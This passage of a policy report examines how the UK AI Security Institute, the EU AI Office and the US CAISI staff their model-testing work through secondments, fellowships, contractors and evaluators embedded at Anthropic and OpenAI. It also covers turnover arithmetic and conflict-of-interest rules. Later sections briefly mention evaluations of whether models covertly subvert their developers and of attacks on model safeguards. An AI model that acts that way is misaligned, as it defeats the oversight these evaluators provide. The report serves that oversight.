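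AISI's special status is the best-supported explanation. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately freed the institute from much of the usual bureaucracy. Jade Leung, then its chief technology officer, also credited the procedure agreed with the Civil Service Commission. Both have an interest in praising the arrangement, but the dates in Brussels also support this explanation. A process that takes six months or more loses candidates to employers who decide faster, even when the pay, the city and the job would have suited them.

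The two bodies also offer different work. AISI promises researchers freedom to choose their projects and to publish. The AI Office's technology specialists also build benchmarks and run evaluations, but they investigate infringements and help draft procedures too. Enforcement has an appeal, since no company can simply refuse an evaluation under the AI Act. Most of the few known moves between the two bodies were to AISI in London, but they also brought higher gross pay and a change of city, so they do not show which kind of work people preferred.

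The evidence is therefore enough to separate the effects of procedure and starting money, at least roughly, from the rest. Pay, nationality, location and the kind of work cannot be separated from one another, because the Commission has never varied one of them while holding the others constant. AISI has also found recruitment difficult, even with all the advantages on its side. The New York Times described recruitment as a challenge for the institute in May 2026, and half of the eight openings that AISI listed in October were standing invitations to express interest.

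The Commission could learn more from its own records, which show how many of the 2024 applicants passed the test, how many received offers, and how many withdrew while they waited. If most withdrew before an offer, a faster process would help more than higher salaries. If most turned offers down, the Commission would have to change the pay, the location or the job.

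## Secondments, fellowships and other temporary appointments

A government that cannot match company pay or hire quickly can borrow people instead. On a secondment, a specialist works for one body while still employed by another, so their salary and pension continue unchanged. A fellowship is similar, except that a third party, often a charity, pays. AISI, the AI Office and CAISI all use such temporary arrangements, but none publishes how many of its staff are on loan.

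### Loans to AISI

Under the Civil Service Commission's rules, a British department may normally take on a secondee for up to two years without an open competition. The home employer keeps paying the salary and usually bills the department for some or all of it, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) saves money only if the home employer chooses to bear the cost. AISI says secondees may also get different benefits from those its own employees receive.

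In a 2024 AISI research advertisement, reposted by the job site Jobijoba, civil servants could apply only on loan, and staff of accredited public bodies only on secondment. Civil servants needed prior agreement to be released, so the home department could refuse, and it would have a strong reason to if the applicant was one of its few good security specialists. A civil servant who is released has a job to go back to.

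Some of AISI's research leaders, such as Yarin Gal, came from universities. AISI has also listed Chris Summerfield, who led a team at Oxford, as research director. AISI gives their titles but not their terms of appointment. Academics can work with AISI without joining it, through a programme that AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes as a bridge between its technical staff and outside researchers.

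AISI's best-known recruits from AI companies left those companies to join, and no company appears to have lent it an evaluator. The closest British case is a fellowship that the government announced in July 2025. Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute $1 million to pay for AI engineers to spend a year inside government, building open-source tools for departments, not testing models.

### National experts in Brussels

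Member states keep paying the salaries of the national experts they second to the Commission, which usually adds living allowances. In May 2024, just before the AI Office opened, the European Commission (2024) asked member states for 20 national experts: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. The posts were for one year, with possible extensions of up to four.

On paper, secondment was quicker than hiring. The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) closed to applications on 25 July and planned for a policy specialist to start by the end of September. People who had applied that March to be technology specialists at the Commission were still waiting for decisions in December.

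But specialists cannot apply directly, because the Commission accepts only applications sent through a country's Permanent Representation, its embassy to the EU. It repeated this rule in a later call (European Commission, 2025). A national ministry therefore has to release one of its own AI experts for a year or more and keep paying them. One later post suggests that ministries do not always put someone forward. *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (European Commission, 2025) offered two years in one of the AI Office's units from early 2026. On 12 December 2025 the Commission readvertised the post with a start in the second quarter, presumably because the first round found nobody suitable.

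The Commission's rules also require national experts to work solely in its interest and take no instructions from home. The experts normally assist permanent officials and cannot commit the Commission on their own. An expert could run the tests in an evaluation under the AI Act, but an official would have to take responsibility for the conclusions.

If all six technology posts were filled and all the experts joined the AI Safety unit, they would equal about a sixth of its 38 staff in July 2026. After their secondments they return to their national administrations, which is a loss to the Office but useful to national regulators.

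### Routes into CAISI

CAISI's December 2025 call for experts offered guest researcher arrangements, among other routes. Guest researchers work at NIST under an agreement, while a university, company or other sponsor normally pays. They are not federal employees, so the centre can bring them in without a vacant post. NIST has long hosted foreign scientists this way. The work CAISI listed included red-teaming AI agents, checking whether language models grade answers reliably, and studying how much AI speeds up people's work.

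Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and qualifying non-profits can lend staff to a federal agency for up to two years. The two sides negotiate who pays and can agree to extend the loan by two more years. Companies cannot lend staff under the Act, so CAISI could borrow a computer scientist from Stanford this way but not an engineer from OpenAI.

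Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would set research-security rules for fellows from outside the federal government, which suggests that lawmakers expect the centre to keep using temporary staff. The bill would also extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035.

The largest new federal scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management announced in December 2025. It aims to bring about 1,000 technologists into agencies for two years, as federal employees on federal pay. Managers can also join on leave from partner companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. It is unclear whether any participant has gone to CAISI.

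Two other fellowships may give CAISI better-informed allies, but neither adds staff to its testing team. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports that 15 technologists joined House and Senate offices in 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) announced a group who will turn ideas into policy, including ideas for improving how the government evaluates frontier models.

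### The Horizon fellowship

The best-known private scheme is run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit that places specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Horizon pays the fellows, at a rate of $113,000 a year for the 2026 cohort, or $75,000 for junior fellows, according to *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website. (Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many regard advanced AI as a potential catastrophe.) Placements last six to 12 months according to that listing and up to two years according to another for the same cohort, so fellows can probably extend.

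By July 2026 Horizon had more than 100 current and former fellows, and more than 90% of the alumni had gone on to full-time work in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* counts more than 150 people across all of Horizon's programmes up to December 2025. Far fewer fellows are in post at any time, since a cohort has about 27.

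Past Horizon fellows have worked at the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST, but that doesn't show that any of them tested models. Given the pay, few probably came from a frontier laboratory. The full rate of $113,000 (about £84,000) is just below what AISI offers a Level 4 researcher. Horizon is good at turning specialists into officials, but an agency that needs someone to read agent transcripts immediately would be unlikely to get a fellow who could do it.

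### What borrowed staff can do

Temporary appointments avoid several obstacles to permanent hiring. The host does not have to create a post, candidates do not have to give up their careers, and a team that is not accepting applications may still be able to take a secondee or fellow. A year may be enough for a narrow job, such as building one cyber range or checking the statistics of one test suite.

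Secondments do not easily avoid the pay problem. A secondee keeps the home employer's salary, and universities and ministries pay less than AI companies. Only someone on loan from an AI company could work in government without giving up company pay.

Secondees' skills also vary, because their home employers decide whom to release. Fewer than a third of the national experts the Commission requested in 2024 were to be technologists, and it did not specify how many should know how to elicit a model's abilities.

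Short stays also do particular damage in enforcement. A case under the AI Act could involve a request for documents, an evaluation, a fine and then a court challenge, which together are likely to take longer than a one-year secondment. The person who ran the test might have left by the time the company's lawyers asked why the agent was limited to 2.5 million tokens. Good records and shared code help, as does pairing each secondee with a permanent colleague, though that takes up the colleague's time. Each early return also leaves another post to fill.

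### Company loans and company shares

A company that lends an engineer to a government evaluator learns how the evaluator tests, and perhaps what it has found in rivals' models. The engineer expects to go back and knows the company will decide on their next promotion. This can matter even if both act honestly. When an agent fails a task, someone has to decide whether to spend another week trying to elicit better performance, and an engineer on loan from the developer may sincerely think the result is good enough.

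Shares create a similar problem for people who have left a developer. Suppose a researcher leaves halfway through a four-year share grant and keeps shares worth £1 million. If a bad test result cut the company's value by 5%, the researcher would lose £50,000, more than a third of the highest salary on AISI's pay ladder. Having the researcher test a rival's models instead would not remove the conflict, because bad news for the rival could raise the value of the shares.

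American law on conflicts of interest is the strictest on paper. Federal employees commit a crime if they work on a matter that would directly affect their own shares or a spouse's, unless the agency grants a waiver or a regulation exempts the holding. The exemptions cover diversified funds and small stakes in listed companies, but not shares in unlisted companies. Employees must also normally stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year. These rules apply to people on loan under the 1970 Act but generally not to guest researchers, even though a company could lend someone by the guest researcher route. NIST therefore has to rely on its agreements with guest researchers.

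Officials have considerable discretion over the waivers. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI as a part-time "special government employee", received waivers in 2025 that let him work on AI policy while keeping investments through his venture capital firm. The New York Times reported that November that many of those investments stood to gain from the policies. Sacks denied any conflict.

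British rules rely more on managers' judgment. Civil servants must declare interests that their work could affect, and the department decides whether they should sell any shares involved or do other work. In 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce that became AISI, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models. The EU Staff Regulations bar officials from handling matters where a personal interest could impair their independence, and from keeping such interests in companies that their institution oversees.

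People usually defend hiring from industry by arguing that nobody else knows enough, which is largely true for elicitation and for judging a developer's internal monitoring. But this is a much better reason to hire people who have left and sold their shares than to borrow people who will return to their employers. A secondee's only extra advantage is more recent knowledge, and a government can get some of that by asking the developer's engineers for help during a test, while its own staff decide what the result means.

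### The removal of Collin Burns

Expertise can offer a specialist little protection against suspicion, as the clearest recent dispute shows, though it concerned a director rather than a secondee. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* said that the White House had stepped in, partly out of antipathy towards the company.

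*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in another direction. The official did not mention a conflict of interest. Anthropic had recently refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply chain risk. Hostility to Anthropic therefore explains the decision at least as well as ethics rules do.

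There was a real conflict of interest, though. When Burns arrived, CAISI's testing partners were OpenAI and Anthropic, as its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI did not come until May. A director who had to stay out of Anthropic's affairs for a year could not have worked with one of the two. A deputy could have handled Anthropic, but this would have somewhat weakened the director's authority.

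The department appointed Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, but he resigned after a few months. NIST's head has since also served as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff opposed the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, because of his links to effective altruism. Christiano still got the job, and in mid-2026 Transformer named him among the strongest technical talent in Washington.

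### Fellowships and their donors

Fellowship donors raise a subtler problem, because they may have no commercial interest in any particular result. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with roots in effective altruism, gave Horizon $2.9 million to start. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. The second grant would pay the $113,000 stipend for almost four cohorts of 27 fellows. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

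In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon was paying fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies working on AI policy. Critics told Politico that the network directed lawmakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as bias, in ways that could suit the leading AI companies. The argument has since become more partisan. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". The same month, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge against organisations outside government.

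Horizon's defenders can point out that its fellows have worked at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, neither of which is an obvious vehicle for effective altruism. Each office can also turn a fellow down, though one with no money for staff will find a free specialist hard to refuse. A donor can still have influence without instructing anyone if the programme attracts people who already share the donor's concerns.

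Donors' views are probably a smaller concern in model testing than company shares are. Colleagues can check a test by rerunning it, which they cannot do with a year of advice to a senator. Donors' views are more likely to affect the choice of what to test, since a fellow who worries mainly about AI escaping human control may neglect fraud. Federal law already bars the simplest abuse, a donor topping up an ordinary federal employee's salary for government work.

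NIST could go further and publish who pays each of CAISI's guests and fellows, and which developers' models they work on. But CAISI's teams are so small that the list would identify individuals, and after what happened to Burns, some might prefer not to come.

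## Why staff leave, and how many must be replaced

Secondees go home after a year or two, and ordinary employees leave too. A testing body can work out how many people it must recruit from the size of its staff and how long they stay:

hires per year = staff ÷ average stay in years + planned growth per year

A body with 100 technical staff who stay two years on average must hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. If they stay three years it must hire about 33, and if they stay four, 25. Each extra year saves fewer hires than the one before, so a body that loses people after two years gains more from keeping them another year than one that already keeps them for three.

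### What a unit of 160 would require

Campaigners want about 160 people to supervise the most advanced models in the EU by 2030. If the AI Safety unit grew from the 36 people it had in July 2026 to 160 over four years, it would need 31 hires a year for growth alone. The unit would average 98 people over that period, so if staff stayed three years on average, about 33 would leave each year and the unit would need roughly 64 hires a year in total. The three-year stay is an assumption, because the Commission has not published how long staff actually stay.

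Over the four years, the unit would hire about 255 people to grow by 124. It would need 48 recruits in the first year and 79 in the fourth, and then 53 a year to stay at 160. In the first two years of its existence, the unit grew by about 18 people a year.

The starting figure is also uncertain. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* traces a target of at least 160 people to the think tank Pour Demain, which applied it to the EU's whole capacity for supervising general-purpose models. That probably includes the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit as well. The two units had 71 people between them in the summer of 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The table shows how many hires a year are needed from either starting figure.

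| Assumed average stay | From 36 to 160 in four years | From 71 to 160 in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80 | 80 |
| 3 years | 64 | 61 |
| 4 years | 56 | 51 |
| 6 years | 47 | 42 |

How long staff stay matters much more than how many there are at the start. A larger starting staff needs less growth but more replacements, so its size makes little difference.

The formula assumes that a steady share of the staff leaves each year, but fixed-term contracts make people leave in batches. If everyone in the safety unit stayed exactly three years, 43 hires a year would be enough for the first three years. In the fourth year the unit would need 74, because everyone hired in the first year would leave, so a manager who planned from the first three years would hire too few people.

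### How long people actually stay

None of the three bodies publishes its turnover or average length of stay. The nearest British figure is in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. In about May 2024, DSIT told Parliament that 148 employees had left since its records began, but it did not give a separate figure for AISI.

Contract terms are more informative. The AISI research post that Jobijoba reposted in 2024 was for a fixed term of 12 to 24 months. If all of AISI's 100 technical staff were on such terms and nobody's contract was renewed, AISI would have to replace 50 to 100 people a year. It surely renews some contracts, but has not said how many.

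Short terms are partly a result of quick hiring. The Civil Service Commission agreed to let AISI hire through exceptions to open competition, which the Commission describes as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period. It let AISI recruit within agreed limits, on condition that AISI reported regularly and held several rounds of interviews, and later raised the number of people AISI could appoint this way. Staff who want to stay beyond their term may need another exception or have to win an open competition.

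The AI Office's newest contracts last one year, and the Commission can extend them to a total of six. Unless some staff won permanent posts, a unit of 160 people on such contracts would have to replace at least 27 a year, even if nobody left early. The moves to AISI that Transformer found in 2025 show that at least two people left that year, but not how long staff stay on average.

Individual cases suggest that AISI's leaders stay for two to three years. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Geoffrey Irving officially started in April 2024 and announced his departure about two years later. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026.

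These cases probably understate how long people stay. AISI has existed only since November 2023, so nobody who has left could have stayed much more than three years, and anyone who will stay longer is still there. A better measure is the number who leave in a year divided by the average number of staff. If 20 of 100 technical staff leave in a year, the implied average stay is five years. AISI, the AI Office and CAISI could publish this rate without identifying anyone, although the numbers at CAISI would be very small.

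CAISI probably has 30 to 40 staff, judging by its budget. If they stay three years on average, 10 to 13 leave each year. In September 2026 none of its teams was hiring.

### Where AISI's people go

Some AISI staff told the New York Times that they had walked away from multimillion-dollar packages, and they called their time at AISI a government "tour of duty", The Star reported. People who think of a job that way expect to leave it. Meanwhile, the companies they turned down have become far more valuable. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026.

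Yet the best-documented departures from AISI were not to AI companies. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that it had been his favourite job so far, but that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and starting a non-profit to research alignment. AISI allows only occasional remote work abroad, according to its *Careers* page, so a higher salary would not have solved his problem. Leung cited personal circumstances. The Cabinet Office announced that she remains AISI's vice-chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Peter Wallich, once a senior risk adviser at AISI, now works for the Constellation Institute, an American non-profit, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

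This sample is skewed towards people who announce their departure publicly, such as a research director who leaves to found an organisation. An engineer who joins OpenAI may only update a LinkedIn page. Still, the cases show that AISI competes for staff with well-funded charities as well as companies.

In 2026, researchers left AISI's alignment team to start a large non-profit called Resolution with people from Timaeus, another research group. Irving presumably had this organisation in mind. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution promised pay well above the norm for non-profits and universities, though without the equity that frontier companies offer. The grant is worth about £119 million, nearly twice AISI's annual budget, although it may have to last several years. Coefficient Giving also helped to start the Horizon fellowship, which brings specialists into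 the American government.

When colleagues leave together, the damage is greater than the formula implies. A team of eight that loses three people over three years can train each replacement in turn, but if all three leave in one month, the remaining five have to run the tests, interview candidates and train newcomers at once. Alignment researchers may not run many capability evaluations, so Resolution's founding probably hurt AISI's testing less than the loss of three elicitation engineers would have.

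A move between governments is less of a loss. The people who moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025 left the Commission with vacancies, but they still test models for a public body.

Reorganisation can also drive people away. In July 2026 the new British government disbanded DSIT, AISI's parent department. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the new department to take 12 months, or three generations of frontier models, to settle. He asked for reassurance that AISI would keep its momentum. There is no public evidence so far that anyone left AISI because of the change.

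### Dismissals and resignations at the American centre

Politics has disrupted the American centre far more. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, announced her departure in early February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. NIST had also just lost its director. The administration left the institute's staff out of the American delegation to that month's AI summit in Paris.

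About two weeks later, *Scoop: NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (Axios, 2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people. The cuts targeted employees on probation, who are typically in their first year and easier to dismiss than established staff. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) pointed out that most of the institute's staff were still on probation because the institute was so new. A cut of about 15% across NIST could therefore have removed most of its AI testers.

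In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025), a law fellow at the University of Texas, thought the damage would last because specialists who had been considering government work would hesitate once they saw how insecure the jobs were. This is a good argument, since a dismissal also deters future applicants. But Frazier described the 497 as AI experts and compared them with the 205 people who received doctorates in AI in 2022, although much of the list consisted of staff who worked on subsidies and research for the semiconductor industry, along with 74 postdoctoral researchers.

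Neither NIST nor the Commerce Department has published how many of the institute's staff lost their jobs, or how many resigned while waiting to find out whether they would lose theirs.

The Commerce Department began another round of layoffs in October 2025, during a government shutdown. The White House budget office said the layoffs covered about 600 people, while a Commerce official put the number closer to 440. Axios (2025), in *Scoop: Trump firings could derail AI action plan*, reported fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST, in a programme that helps small manufacturers and another that promotes good management. Neither programme tests AI models. A judge temporarily blocked the layoffs within weeks.

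CAISI next lost two directors. Collin Burns held the post for four days in April 2026, and Chris Fall replaced him. In July, *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns* (Axios, 2026) reported that Fall was leaving after three months. *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (24matins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, CAISI still had no permanent director.

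The public record includes the departures of three directors in about 18 months but no confirmed dismissal of an evaluator. Evaluators who resigned would not appear in it, so the true loss could be anything from nobody to a large part of the staff. Even if every evaluator stayed, the lack of a director would matter, because a director has to ask Congress for money, agree with companies on what the centre can test, and persuade candidates that the centre will still exist in two years.

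### What a departing evaluator takes away

When an evaluator leaves a well-run team, the team keeps the code for tasks and scaffolds, the transcripts of past runs, and the results. AISI has put much of this kind of knowledge into shared software and its Engineering Playbook. It also advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager* to shape the tools and working methods that many of its teams rely on. The manager would mainly persuade and coach colleagues, without formal authority over them, so teams in a hurry could still use their own tools and methods.

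Staff rarely record why they made a choice. A successor may find that a cyber test has open internet access and not know whether a colleague weighed the danger last month or copied the setting from an older test. Writing down the reason and a date for reviewing it would prevent this, and takes a few minutes.

Documentation preserves judgement less well. An engineer who has read thousands of transcripts can often tell whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it misread one line of output. A newcomer can study annotated examples, but learns mostly by reading new transcripts with someone experienced. When an engineer leaves, the team also loses their contacts at the developers and any security clearance they held, which a replacement from abroad may need years to qualify for.

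If each recruit works at half speed for the first six months, a body with 100 staff loses the equivalent of 12 or 13 people while recruits learn the job when staff stay two years, and about eight when they stay three. These figures exclude the time colleagues spend teaching recruits and any gap before a replacement arrives. The Civil Service Commission notes that AI specialists are used to going from application to first day in about a week, so a company can usually hire an evaluator much faster than a government can replace one.

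Departures at the end of a fixed-term contract are easier to plan for than resignations, because managers know the date in advance. AISI could recruit a successor three months before the contract ends and have the two work together. The overlap would cost about £26,000 in extra salary at the middle of AISI's pay scale.

### Joining a company one has tested

An evaluator who joins a developer may know which tasks a government keeps secret, how far its testers usually push a model and where a rival's safeguards are weak. If the developer trained a model on the secret tasks, even by accident, the next test would measure memory instead of ability. Government rules on such moves rely heavily on disclosure and the former official's good faith.

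In Britain, the Business Appointment Rules require civil servants below the senior grades to ask permission to take a new job in certain cases, such as when they have dealt with the company officially or seen commercially sensitive information about its competitors. Most people who test models at AISI would meet both conditions. The department can approve the move, impose a waiting period or forbid the person to lobby the government. The restrictions normally last one year after departure, or two for the most senior officials. The rules are not law, and the government has few ways to punish someone who ignores them.

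Published advice on politicians shows what the reviewers look for. *Advice Letter*, on former prime minister Rishi Sunak's job as a senior adviser to Anthropic, notes that his personal dealings with the company had been limited to one roundtable and possibly some large events. The reviewers found no suggestion that he had made decisions in office in the hope of getting the job. They could find the same of an AISI evaluator, but could hardly describe the evaluator's dealings with the company as limited after weeks of work on its unreleased models.

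Public office and company work can also overlap. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency, when he accepted a job at Anthropic. A Commons committee chair objected to the job, which a letter published by UK Parliament called a global lobbying role. Clifford gave up the ARIA post in September 2026 so that the new job would not distract from the agency's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). Clifford was not an evaluator, but his case suggests that political pressure can end such an overlap when formal rules are unclear.

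American law generally lets former officials join AI companies but restricts what they do there. Former federal employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, in which they took a substantial part. A former CAISI tester could therefore join OpenAI, but probably could not argue with CAISI about the results of a test they had run. Disclosing trade secrets learned in government is a crime. Current employees must also stay out of matters affecting a company while they negotiate a job with it, which could remove a tester from an evaluation halfway through.

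The EU's rules give the employer the most power over where staff go next. For two years after leaving, former staff must tell their institution about a new job. If the job relates to their work in their last three years there and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or impose conditions. The Commission could in principle stop an AI Office evaluator from joining a company they had investigated.

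Strict limits on where staff can work next protect tests but make the jobs harder to fill. AISI tests models from all the leading developers, so a one-year ban on joining any company it had tested would keep its former staff out of most of the best-paid jobs in their field. People who plan to work in government only for a short time might then decide not to join.

A short, paid waiting period would deter fewer people. With 100 technical staff and a three-year average stay, about 33 leave each year. Paying all of them for three months at the average salary would cost about £1 million a year including National Insurance, or 1.5% of AISI's budget. Paying only those who join developers would cost less. Three months would give AISI time to replace the secret tasks that departing staff knew best, but they could still use their general knowledge of how AISI tests models.

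## Contractors, outside evaluators and automation as substitutes for staff

A public body that loses a third of its technical staff every year has good reason to rely on others for some of its testing. It can hire contractors, use evaluators who work inside AI companies, share the testing with other governments, or give more of the work to AI agents. With any of these options, it still needs its own experts to choose what to test and decide whether to believe the results.

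### Experts and contractors for the AI Office

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission may appoint experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The experts must be independent of every AI provider, and the Commission can demand access to the model for them, including its source code. It can choose them from the Scientific Panel, the 60 experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can also send the Office a formal alert about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk across the EU, and the Office can respond with an evaluation.

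Most panel members presumably have other jobs. If each gave the Office ten days a year, they would contribute 600 days, roughly what three full-time officials work in a year. That might be enough to settle a scientific dispute in an enforcement case, but it is too little to build tests and keep them up to date.

The Commission turned to contractors for that work. In July 2025 it opened a tender funded by the EU's Digital Europe Programme, with bids due by 25 August, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The tender was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of systemic risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks or sociotechnical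 risks. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents across all of these risks.

The contractors' tasks cover nearly everything an evaluation team does. In each risk area, they hold workshops with the Office to agree on scenarios and the thresholds at which a result should cause concern. They build evaluations that only the Commission can see, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure for assessing risk from the scores. On request, they attack models' safeguards or run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. They also brief the Office on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques.

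The budget is small for such a long list. If the contracts run for three years and a specialist costs €200,000 a year including overheads, €9.08 million pays for about 15 people at a time. That is two or three per lot, and the sixth lot's budget must also cover software. Fifteen is about half the minimum for an in-house team covering all five risks.

Technopolis Group, a research and consulting firm, won the sociotechnical work. According to the firm's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026), its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. It is unclear who won the other five lots, and no results from any of the contracts appear to be public. Still, Technopolis began work within five months of the deadline for bids, faster than the Office hired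 some of its own specialists in 2024.

The Office still makes the hardest decisions itself. Its officials, not the contractor, must object in a workshop when a scenario is implausible or a threshold is too lenient. They must also be able to run the private evaluations after 2028, or pay someone else to. If a company challenges a result in court, the Commission will have to defend the method as its own.

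Other EU bodies can help a little. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office. Pisonero Hernández reported that Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. The Commission's own scientists run the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which mainly examines the algorithms of large online platforms. Both bodies have other duties, and neither was set up to elicit the capabilities of frontier models.

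Britain buys less of the testing itself. AISI paid about £64,000 for an outside review of its risk assessment methods, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*. A contract of that size is useful because AISI already had methods for the reviewer to criticise. AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, also awarded an organisation a £720,000 contract to find and recruit experts for the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research (*International Resource*, 2025).

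### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

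Anthropic went furthest towards meeting this criticism. In October it began giving a team of six from METR employee-like access, including company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic compared the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove information in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, also evaluate Anthropic's models, with less access and narrower rights to publish.

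METR's first such assessment shows how much a few skilled people can do with this kind of access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held some 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. In about half a person-year of work, they produced an estimate that no one without such access could have made. They found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

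In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the categories it announced in October, though the assessment began in August and may have followed older terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR partly disagreed with the company. It accepted that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

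A Commons committee asked for the full report in late November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the omitted material could help other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's commercial concern is reasonable, and a confidential copy would largely meet it. But the committee would still need someone who could judge whether the withheld evidence supported METR's conclusion.

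OpenAI signed more limited agreements with four assessors in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months checking whether training encourages models to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company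 for more than $5 billion.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, decides on requests for further access, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

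NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat, and that Apollo's staff had to involve the company before any substantive talk with an employee it had not approved in advance. Lack of access to the chat is a serious limitation for an evaluator, because employees tend to mention problems there before anyone has written them up. Researchers told NPR that the access fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. OpenAI answered that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

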